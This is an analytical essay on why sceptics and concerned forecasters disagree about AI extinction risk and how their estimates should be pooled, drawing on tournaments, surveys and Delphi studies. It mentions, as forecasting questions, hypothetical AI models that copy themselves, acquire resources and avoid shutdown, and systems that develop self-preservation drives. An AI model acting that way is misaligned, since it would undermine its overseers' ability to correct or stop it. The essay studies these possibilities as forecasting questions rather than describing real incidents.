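The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the analysis's typical pair, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If the testers found these abilities, the estimates would rise to 0.22% and 30.5%, widening the gap. If they didn't, the estimates would fall to 0.196% and 19.4%. Given the pair's pooled 22% chance of a positive finding, the gap would shrink by about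 5% on average.

Unlike Alice and Bob, these two would still disagree about the risk after learning the same fact, as we would expect if they had different world models.

The 5% figure understates how much short-term evidence could matter. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold after a positive finding, from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned group's median would stay at 25%. In odds, the gap between the medians would fall from about 330-fold to 33-fold. This narrowing hardly affects the average because the median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance. Participants also considered each crux separately, so nobody knows how they would react to several surprises at once.

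Alex Lawsen, who commented on the report, pointed out that people may also imagine different events when they read the same question. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person might picture one that defies powerful governments, while a sceptic might picture a harmless case that only technically meets the wording. If so, some of their disagreement would disappear once they were considering a real event.

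### Similar totals over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider range of harms from AI over a longer period. These harms were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
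| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The medians for the periods don't add up to the totals, because the middle person can be a different one each time.

The groups still disagree widely about extinction. The sceptics' median probability that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, while the concerned group's was 12%. The sceptics' total may consist largely of milder harms. For a large drop in well-being by 2100 through human misuse of AI, their median was 4%, higher than the concerned group's 2%.

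The totals suggest that the groups disagree about timing. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics argued that some important tasks may need people for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots will lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that society develops powerful AI by 2100 but doesn't deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

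The risk estimates go together with other beliefs, as the world-model explanation predicts. The clearest example is the chance participants gave of the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned participants' answers ranged from 15% to 75% and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%, with no overlap.

The 22 participants disagreed much more about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, and four thought it would make no difference. The other eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, because it would show that people can control powerful AI. Both groups were split internally, although people who share a world model should at least agree on the direction of the effect.

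### Which assumptions separate the groups

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining gap to four questions about AI. The groups disagreed about how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond to the danger.

Differences that go beyond AI lay behind these questions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that many large animals died out after humans reached their continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone,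 while the concerned group thought it was that humanity will survive alongside something smarter than itself.

One concerned participant described this as a disagreement about the default. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those. Suppose two people agree that each of four safeguards has an independent 30% chance of failing. If one thinks a catastrophe requires all four to fail, that person's estimate is 0.8%. If the other thinks one failure is enough, the estimate is 76%. Neither better measurement nor more careful arithmetic would resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on the inputs. They would have to settle whether one working safeguard is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

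### Evidence from other groups

Severin Field looked for similar patterns among AI experts in general. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 111 experts rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, and their answers formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophic risk is generally exaggerated. Those in the other cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, and tended to agree that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

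These clusters group statements, not people. Field linked two statements if the answers to them had a correlation of at least 0.25, and at that level one answer explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. A population spread evenly from relaxed to worried, with no gap in the middle, would produce the same links. At least one in five respondents also mixed the two outlooks, since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. The survey didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe, so it can't show whether the clusters predict AI risk estimates.

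Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. 63% of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and self-preservation. Those who knew the idea better were somewhat less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. But worried people have more reason to read about safety, and lack of knowledge can't explain the scepticism of those who spent 80 hours on the subject in 2023.

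Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments instead of survey answers. They used a group of language models to break down statements about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and conclusions. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and classified the points on which each pair fundamentally conflicted. If people were equally likely to disagree about every kind of premise, the shares in the two columns below would match.

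| Kind of premise | Share of fundamental disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The rest concerned definitions. The guests disagreed about current facts only half as often as one would expect. This suggests that they mostly interpret shared evidence differently, rather than each side knowing things the other doesn't.

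The analysis found that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree fundamentally on three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether friendly AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures to new technology applies when there is no second chance. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable.

Across all the guests, however, the arguments don't reduce to two models. Koçak and colleagues counted 38 causal mechanisms on one side and 32 on the other. One of the most common pessimistic mechanisms, a superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans, came from only 12 speakers. The method also covers only the reasons people give in public, which may not be why they hold their opinions. Someone who is worried for no clear reason can still give a well-structured argument when an interviewer asks for one.

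A Delphi study asks experts the same questions several times, showing them one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 experts from September to November 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. Their median estimates of expected harm were similar, but they disagreed sharply about the probability of the worst level, which included more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion and comparable damage to society. The disagreement was greater for risks without a historical record, such as misaligned AI.

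World models matter most where data are lacking, so they could explain this pattern. Noise could explain it just as well, since people without a historical rate have to guess. The worst level also covered such different events that two experts may have had different catastrophes in mind. Stable answers wouldn't prove much in this study either, because the later questionnaires came with each person's earlier answers filled in, and keeping them took no effort. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that the Delphi method could not, but the 2023 project gives little reason to expect that.

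At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares surveyed, newcomers to the subject often raised their estimates, while self-described experts mostly kept theirs. This fits the idea that people acquire a world model as they learn about AI and then judge later arguments by it. It also raises the possibility that the model they acquire depends on whom they hear first.

### Could something else keep the estimates apart?

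None of these samples can show how common the camps are. The adversarial collaboration chose its participants for their extreme views, so a large gap between the groups was part of the design. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave an estimate of 5% and would have qualified for neither group. Podcast hosts look for guests with strong opinions, and the Harvard audience was self-selected. Field's survey had a response rate of about 10%, and most of its safety researchers came from one fellowship programme. The Delphi panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of them self-nominated.

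Self-selection could also have put people with different habits of thought into different groups. People who find long theoretical arguments convincing are more likely to take up AI safety, while those who trust historical rates are probably more likely to do well in short-term tournaments and become superforecasters. This would explain why the groups disagreed before they had talked to each other. This explanation is compatible with rival world models, since it only describes how people who hold them end up in separate professions.

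Stubbornness is a more serious rival explanation. The sceptics had already committed to low numbers in the XPT, and people like to appear consistent. But some participants did change their estimates. Three concerned participants lowered theirs when governments started to respond to AI. Every sceptic had put the probability of extinction below 1% in 2022, but at least one gave 3% at the start of the 2023 project, though the question was slightly broader.

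More evidence for group loyalty comes from the 2023 project. The crux for 2030 from which each group would learn most was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, this meant the median superforecaster raising their estimate of extinction from AI to at least 5%. For the concerned group, it meant at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halving their estimates of existential catastrophe. If the researchers did so, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates.

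Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence. If someone whose reasoning you trust becomes worried, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. That is a sensible way to learn, but it has much the same effect as loyalty, because each side changes its views only in response to its own authorities. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by attributing the same argument to different people.

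A coherent world model should also yield consistent answers, and the evidence on this is mixed. Participants considered a scenario in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37%. After about an hour's thought, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without any such incidents, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several later lowered them substantially because policymakers were paying attention.

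Rosenberg and colleagues take the disagreements within each group as a sign that they were measuring many sets of views about AI risk instead of two. The stable part seems to be a broad outlook on how fast the world usually changes, which arguments deserve trust, and whether survival or catastrophe is the default. People with the same outlook can still reach very different numbers, so rival models explain the gap between the groups well but explain the 30-million-fold spread among the sceptics poorly.

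## What two camps imply for a pooled estimate

The two-camp view holds that AI risk estimates cluster around two values. A histogram is an unreliable check for this because its shape depends on the scale. On the probability scale, noise alone can produce clusters near 0% and 100%.

### Two peaks without any camps

Suppose there are no camps. Everybody has the same evidence, it supports even odds, and people's errors in log-odds follow a normal distribution with variance σ². If *x* is a person's log-odds and *p* is the matching probability, the density of the reported probabilities is

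f(p) = [1 / (σ√(2π))] × exp(−x² / 2σ²) × 1 / (p(1 − p))

The last factor converts between log-odds and probability. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a forecast of 50% to 73%, but raises a forecast of 99% only to 99.6%, so forecasts near 0% or 100% can be far apart in log-odds but close in probability.

At a peak, the slope of ln f is zero. Differentiating with respect to *p* gives the condition

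2p − 1 − x/σ² = 0

Since 2p − 1 equals tanh(x/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, the condition becomes

x = σ² tanh(x/2)

Even odds (x = 0) always satisfy the equation. The right-hand side has slope σ²/2 at zero and flattens out further away. If σ² is 2 or less, the curve never rises above the line x for positive x, so 50% is the only peak. If σ² is more than 2, the curve rises above the line just to the right of zero and crosses it again at a larger x, with a matching crossing below zero by symmetry. The distribution then has two peaks, at those crossings, and a trough at 50%.

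| Standard deviation of log-odds | Typical error in odds | Peaks on the probability scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 2.7 | 50% |
| 2 | Factor of 7.4 | 2.1% and 97.9% |
| 3 | Factor of 20 | 0.01% and 99.99% |

If the evidence supports 50%, a second peak appears once the variance in log-odds exceeds 2. That is a standard deviation of 1.41, or a typical error of about a factor of four in odds, which is small for this subject. If the evidence supports 5%, the variance has to exceed about 6.4. The five forecasts in the first section, from 0.01% to 95%, have a variance of about 24. A single bell curve in log-odds with their mean and variance would put 58% of answers below a probability of 10%, 14% above 90%, and only 28% in between. A reader could easily mistake a histogram of those answers for two separate camps of sceptics and doomsayers.

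Plotting estimates on the probability scale can also hide camps. Groups centred on 0.01% and 1% differ by a factor of 100, but both fall in the first bar of an ordinary histogram.

### What real camps would look like

On a logarithmic scale, the XPT's answers don't fall into two groups. Apart from two very low answers, the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly from one in a thousand to near certainty. AI experts and superforecasters don't form two separate camps either. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates between 0.25% and 12%, so at least a quarter of them gave a lower estimate than the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

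This is weak evidence against camps, though, because twenty-nine answers are too few to show the shape of a distribution reliably. The usual plot also takes the logarithm of the probability instead of the odds, which puts 50% and 99.99% very close together and would make a group of near-certain people hard to distinguish from the undecided.

Two real camps could look like one even in a large sample. Two equally large, equally spread bell curves add up to a distribution with two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Camps centred on 0.1% and 50% are 6.9 units of log-odds apart, so they would produce two peaks if estimates within each camp typically differed from its centre by less than a factor of about 32 in odds. The XPT's two medians are only 2.1 units apart, so its groups would produce two peaks only if the typical difference were less than a factor of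 three. But the superforecasters' estimates alone spanned eleven orders of magnitude.

Two peaks in log-odds would be better evidence of two camps than two peaks in probabilities, because a single bell curve of errors in log-odds can't produce them. They still wouldn't prove it, because a survey that recruits from both ends of the range of opinion will find two peaks in any population. The 2023 adversarial collaboration recruited this way, so a plot of its 22 participants would have shown two peaks. People also favour round numbers such as 1%, 10% and 50%, which creates small peaks at those values.

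People's reasons are a better basis for grouping them than their risk estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models how AI could affect growth and survival, credits Field's survey with identifying two polarized camps, one with low risk estimates and one with high. That goes beyond the survey, which found correlated opinions but never asked for a probability. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* more usefully sorts well-known people by whether they think external controls on AI are sufficient, and only then considers their estimates. It identifies four positions, from "tractable" to "near-certain", instead of two.

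A proper test would collect both reasons and estimates from the same people, then group the people by their reasons alone. If there are two camps, few people should hold a mixture of the two sets of reasons, and estimates should differ much more between the groups than within them. A person's group should also help predict their answers to questions that weren't used to form the groups. No published survey of AI forecasters has done all of this.

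The XPT contains one hint that forecasters belong to camps. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and also overestimated other people's long-term forecasts of AI risk. People who mostly talk to others with the same outlook would make that mistake, but so would anyone who assumes that others think as they do, whether or not they belong to a camp.

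### A number that nobody holds

Suppose the camps are real, one puts the risk at 0.1% and the other at 50%, and an outsider finds them equally credible. Averaging the probabilities gives 25%, and averaging the log-odds gives 3.1%. Hardly anyone in either camp would accept either number, but that is a far stronger objection to the 3.1% than to the 25%.

Suppose an insurer sells a policy that pays £100 if a lesser AI disaster happens, and the same camps disagree about this disaster in the same way.

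| Premium | Expected result if the sceptics are right | Expected result if the worried camp is right | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| £25.05 (arithmetic pool) | £24.95 profit | £24.95 loss | £0 |
| £3.07 (log-odds pool) | £2.97 profit | £46.93 loss | £21.98 loss |

At £25.05, the insurer's expected gain if one camp is right offsets its expected loss if the other is. The insurer who charges this premium doesn't believe in a model that puts the risk at 25%. The lower premium has no such justification. It would be fair if a third model, on which the risk is 3.1%, were true, but neither camp has proposed one.

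If the two camps are real, the gap between them is evidence against the noise model, in which the evidence supports the log-odds pool of 3.1% and everybody has misread it. Under that model, answers should be most common around 3%. But if each camp's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, fewer than 1% of people will give an answer between 1.2% and 7.9%. A single bell curve with the same overall mean and spread would put 22% of them there.

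25% is still not a good description of what people think. Keith warned that an average can describe a climate nobody believes in. That warning also applies to the mixture if readers mistake it for an expert opinion.

### Who decides how much each camp counts?

When a survey counts everybody equally, each camp's weight depends on whom the organisers recruited. The Forecasting Research Institute invited superforecasters and experts to the XPT because each group had a distinctive claim to knowledge about the future. It did not try to recruit them in proportion to how likely they were to be right. The question about extinction by 2100 happened to be answered by 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. To see how these numbers affect a pooled estimate, suppose everyone gave their group's median.

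| Weights | Arithmetic pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for each person (88 at 0.38%, 29 at 3%) | 1.03% | 0.64% |
| Equal for each group | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| Equal for each person, with the group sizes swapped | 2.35% | 1.81% |

Pooling log-odds with equal weight per group gives almost the same answer as pooling probabilities with equal weight per person, so the number of people from each camp could offset the choice of average. Weighting matters more when the camps are further apart. If the 88 had said 0.1% and the 29 had said 50%, pooling probabilities would give 12.5% with equal weight per person and 25% with equal weight per group. Pooling log-odds would give 0.55% and 3.1%, respectively.

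Response rates matter for the same reason. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers thought the 2023 survey of 2,778 authors leaned towards alarm, and that the survey's organiser, AI Impacts, had received money from groups that promote effective altruism. The funding doesn't show that the answers are biased, but they could be biased unintentionally if researchers' willingness to answer varied with their views. If a fifth of researchers say 50% and the rest say 0.1%, the true mean is 10.1%. If the worried fifth are twice as likely to reply, they make up a third of the respondents and the mean rises to 16.7%. The log-odds pool rises from 0.4% to 1.0%.

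When there are two camps, the median is less stable than the averages, so using it is not a safe way to avoid choosing between those averages. In a survey of 59 sceptics and 58 worried people, the median is 0.1%. Adding two more worried people would raise it to 50%.

Giving each group equal weight looks fairer, though the result depends on how the analyst defines the groups. The XPT also had 15 general experts on existential risk, and counting them separately from the AI experts would cut the superforecasters' weight from a half to a third. Equal weights for the four positions on Simon Fraser's page would give half of the total to the two that regard control as inadequate or alignment as unsolvable. No way of counting groups is neutral, and it is better for an analyst to choose the weights openly than to let a survey's mailing list determine them.

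### An institution that lasts 10 years or 1,000

A mixture also behaves differently over time from an ordinary probability. In the 2021 debate, Toby Ord imagined two experts who estimate an institution's annual chance of failing, one at 10% and the other at 0.1%. The arithmetic pool is 5.05%, which implies an average lifespan of about 20 years. The log-odds pool is about 1%, which implies roughly 100 years. But the experts' own estimates imply 10 and 1,000 years, so if each is equally likely to be right, the expected lifespan is 505 years.

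Another commenter in the debate explained why 5.05% can be the right chance of failure even though 20 years is the wrong lifespan. Each year without a failure is evidence for the expert who said 0.1%, so the estimated rate should fall over time, but the 20-year figure assumes it stays fixed. If the experts start with equal weights, Bayes' rule gives the following.

| Years survived | Weight of the 10% model | Chance of failure in the next year |
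|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.15% |

The institution has a 48% chance of lasting 50 years. A constant annual risk of 5.05% would make that chance 7.5%, and the log-odds pool's constant rate would make it 59%. The expected lifespan of 505 years is also misleading, because the institution has a one-in-three chance of failing within its first ten.

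Ord first suggested working out the consequences under each estimate and combining the results only at the end. He later said an ideal method would use the whole distribution of estimates, because reducing it to one number loses information. Jaime Sevilla agreed that the spread matters when people can still learn more, since it shows how far the pooled number is likely to move. A government has little to gain from waiting for better evidence if all experts put the risk at 25%. If the 25% comes from pooling camps at 0.1% and 50%, the government could gain a great deal from research into which camp is closer to the truth, provided it has time to act on the result.

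The comparison with AI is limited because the institution faces the same risk every year, which makes each quiet year informative. People who expect danger from systems much more capable than today's don't predict many failures before those systems exist, so quiet years until then would barely shift the weights.

### One pool, or a pool for each camp

The simplest response to two camps is to combine everyone's estimates in a single mixture, the method that Ord and Alex Mennen defended. This handles the gap between the camps correctly if the weights are right. But people within a camp share a model and differ partly by error, and the mixture treats each erroneous estimate as if it might reflect a separate model. If someone carelessly answers 60% when their reasoning supports 6%, that answer raises the pooled estimate as much as a carefully considered 60% would.

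A single log-odds pool, which Sevilla uses by default, handles errors of that kind better. But he makes an exception for mutually exclusive models, so a single pool is the wrong method if the camps are real.

An analyst can combine Sevilla's default and his exception by pooling log-odds within each camp, to reduce noise, and then averaging the two resulting probabilities, weighted by how likely each camp's model is to be right. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the final medians were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned participants. If we use these medians in place of each camp's pooled estimate, the combined estimate depends on the weights as follows.

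| Weight of the concerned group's model | Two-stage pool |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 10.1% |
| 75% | 15.0% |

One log-odds pool of the same two medians, equally weighted, would give 1.7%.

The two-stage method is especially useful for AI risk because the tiny answers that distort an ordinary log-odds pool have little effect on its result. If the sceptics' pool fell from 0.12% to exactly zero, the result with equal weights would fall only from 10.06% to 10%. The worried camp's estimate and the weight given to its model are the two things worth arguing about, because they determine nearly all of the result.

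The weakness of averaging the two camps' pooled estimates is that somebody has to decide who belongs in each camp. The five forecasters gave 0.01%, 0.1%, 5%, 50% and 95%. If the one who says 5% belongs with the sceptics, the camps' pools are 0.17% and 81%, and the equally weighted mixture is 41%. If that person belongs with the worried camp, the pools are 0.03% and 50%, and the mixture is 25%. The median AI researcher in 2023 said 5%, so this borderline case isn't rare. And if there are no camps and the five estimates are noisy readings of one number, a large group spread in the same way would support 3.8%, and dividing it in two would raise the estimate without any evidence for the increase. The method needs evidence from forecasters' reasons, of a kind that surveys have so far failed to collect.

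### Keeping the numbers apart

Analysts can also report each camp's estimates separately instead of pooling them, as Keith advised in climate science. *The Economics of p(doom)* does something similar. Its model multiplies the probabilities of several steps on the way to catastrophe, and the paper presents a few illustrative scenarios, each matched to a named expert's estimate. It makes no prediction because the true figure is uncertain.

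Reporting the two camps' estimates separately shows readers that the experts disagree, and it avoids presenting a pooled figure that nobody believes. But readers must then weigh the estimates themselves, and a minister who reads "0.1% or 50%" may well choose whichever figure supports a decision already made.

However, readers can interpret a single number very differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how millions of people learned in September that AI researchers discuss the chance of human extinction. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but the public heard something more like an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the opposite reaction from Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist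 because her estimate was only 15%.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts for more than one number. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, you might estimate the probability of rolling a star as one in three. But you know only that at least one side has a star and at least two are blank, so the probability could be anywhere from one in six, which Lohn calls the Belief, to four in six, which he calls the Plausibility. The gap between the two measures your ignorance about the unseen sides.

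An expert on AI would likewise divide 100% among evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. The expert's stated probability is the share for catastrophe divided by the sum of the shares for and against. Lohn shows that a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% could have the same Belief.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
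| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Worried expert | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

These two would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about how strong the case against it is. Lohn doesn't think this happened in the 2023 collaboration, where participants' reasons suggest that the concerned group did see more evidence for catastrophe. But nobody asked the participants about this, and two extra questions would have settled it.

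The method is a good way to find out what a number means, but it doesn't remove the problem of pooling, because there are several rules for combining these assessments too. Two popular ones, Dempster's and Yager's, give different results for a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 50% who both claim to have no ignorance. Dempster's rule gives 0.1%, because it treats the worried expert's 50% as no evidence either way. Yager's rule counts the conflict between the two experts as ignorance, and gives a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 50%. That range describes the disagreement fairly, but it helps the minister about as much as reporting the two estimates separately. Lohn admits that the rules can produce strange and varied results, and says the main aim is to think and communicate more clearly about risk.

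### Refusing to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to set such estimates aside, whether pooled or not, though they accept forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject, and that nobody can justify any estimate of the probability of extinction from AI.

They consider three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. The first is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents. People have compared AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The second is to derive the number from a theory. This works for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts and some physics show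 how often large ones should occur, but there is no comparable theory of technical progress and government. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which only a good record on other questions can support.

In their view, a track record can't help either, because it hardly shows whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be confident that the first would score better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

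Those figures depend heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. A test made up only of rare events would need even fewer. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore detectable in principle. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they say that skill at other questions may not carry over to this one.

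Critics of pooling argue that forecasters may share the same biases and that none of them has a sound basis for a number. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI will change the world, and hobby forecasters overlap with the effective altruism community. These are good reasons to distrust weighting each camp by its number of forecasters, but weaker reasons to distrust a mixture whose weights are set some other way.

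One of the biases they describe may not be a bias. If the event happens, the logarithmic score's penalty grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero, so they argue that an unsure forecaster will report the high end of their range. They specify in a footnote that such a forecaster should report the mean of the range, although the median might be closer to what we call a true belief. But for someone unsure which of several rival models is right, the mean is the correct probability. A person who gives equal weight to 0.1%, 1% and 30% should report 10.4%. The median would be 1% however high the third model's estimate was.

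Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should use forecasts of nearer and better-defined outcomes, such as AI's effects on the economy, instead of forecasts of extinction. They favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the danger.

A reader answered that if nobody can say how large the risk is, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a respectable political principle about who must justify themselves, but it doesn't make the risk small. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the XPT, makes the more practical point that without a shared set of probabilities, people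 find it much harder to discuss where they disagree about policy.

Their test for policies also implies weights for the camps, as any decision does. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that costs 100. It fails the test because, on the sceptics' estimate of 0.1%, its expected benefit is less than its cost. But if the worried camp's estimate of 50% gets a weight above about 2%, the expected benefit exceeds the cost, so a government that rejects the precaution is acting as though the weight were lower.

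## Whether events can show which camp is right

A government that has to decide how much weight to give each camp would do better to judge them by how well each has predicted events than to rely on an official's hunch. But an event can shift the weights only if the camps gave it different probabilities beforehand.

Suppose the camps start with equal weights, and the worried camp gives an event a 60% chance while the sceptics give it 50%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, so the worried camp's weight rises to about 55% and the sceptics' falls to about 45%. If it doesn't happen, the worried camp's weight falls to about 44%. Because the forecasts are so close, it would take roughly 150 independent events of this kind, on average, to bring the worried camp's weight to 95%, even if the true chance were 60% every time.

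An event that one camp considers nearly impossible is far more informative. If the worried camp gives it a 20% chance and the sceptics give it 1%, its occurrence raises the worried camp's weight from 50% to 95%. After its 2023 adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute proposed looking for such events, which it called "red and green flags". But they seldom happen. Even the worried camp gives this one an 80% chance of not happening, in which case its weight would fall only to 45%.

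### How the XPT forecasts turned out

The XPT asked 172 questions in 2022, and 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities each group gave to what AI systems went on to achieve. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

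| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Neither group predicted the four results well, but the experts did better on each. All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so they were not independent. An outsider who began with equal weights and treated them as a single surprise, using the experts' average probability of 24.6% and the other group's 9.7%, should give the experts about 72%. If the results had been independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and the same outsider would give the experts 98%.

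Even that figure is only a weight for predicting AI progress. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists expect more from their own technology than outsiders do, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI experts' lead would then be weaker evidence that they understand AI.

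The institute also found that participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An analyst therefore can't use the participants' records so far to weight their AI risk estimates.

The result doesn't rule out a modest connection between forecasting skill and risk estimates. Accuracy on 38 questions depends partly on luck, which weakens its correlation with anything else. In the forecasting study that tested people twice, the correlation between the two accuracy scores was as low as 0.26 for one format. If the XPT scores were equally unreliable, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from zero among 169 people. The 38 questions also covered bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons, so someone could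 be a good judge of AI and still get a mediocre score.

### Near-term forecasts since 2025

The institute's continuing panel, LEAP, should eventually provide a much longer record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the panel's first three rounds of questions. Experts and superforecasters showed no statistically significant difference in 69% of the forecasts that bear clearly on AI progress. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. The experts disagreed much more with one another, but their professions didn't explain these differences. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce.

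By spring 2026 the superforecasters had caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The table combines their median answers with some from 2025 and some from the later round on major risks, which the institute ran in May and June.

| Question | Year asked | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 2025 | 20% | 8% |
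| Share of US sales of newly approved drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 2025 | 25% | 45% |
| AI succeeds on 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2026 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Most panelists agree that artificial general intelligence exists, if they ever do | 2026 | 2050 | 2047 |
| AI causes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 2026 | 62% | 70% |
| The US, UK or EU restricts an AI release on safety grounds by 2030 | 2026 | 50% | 50% |

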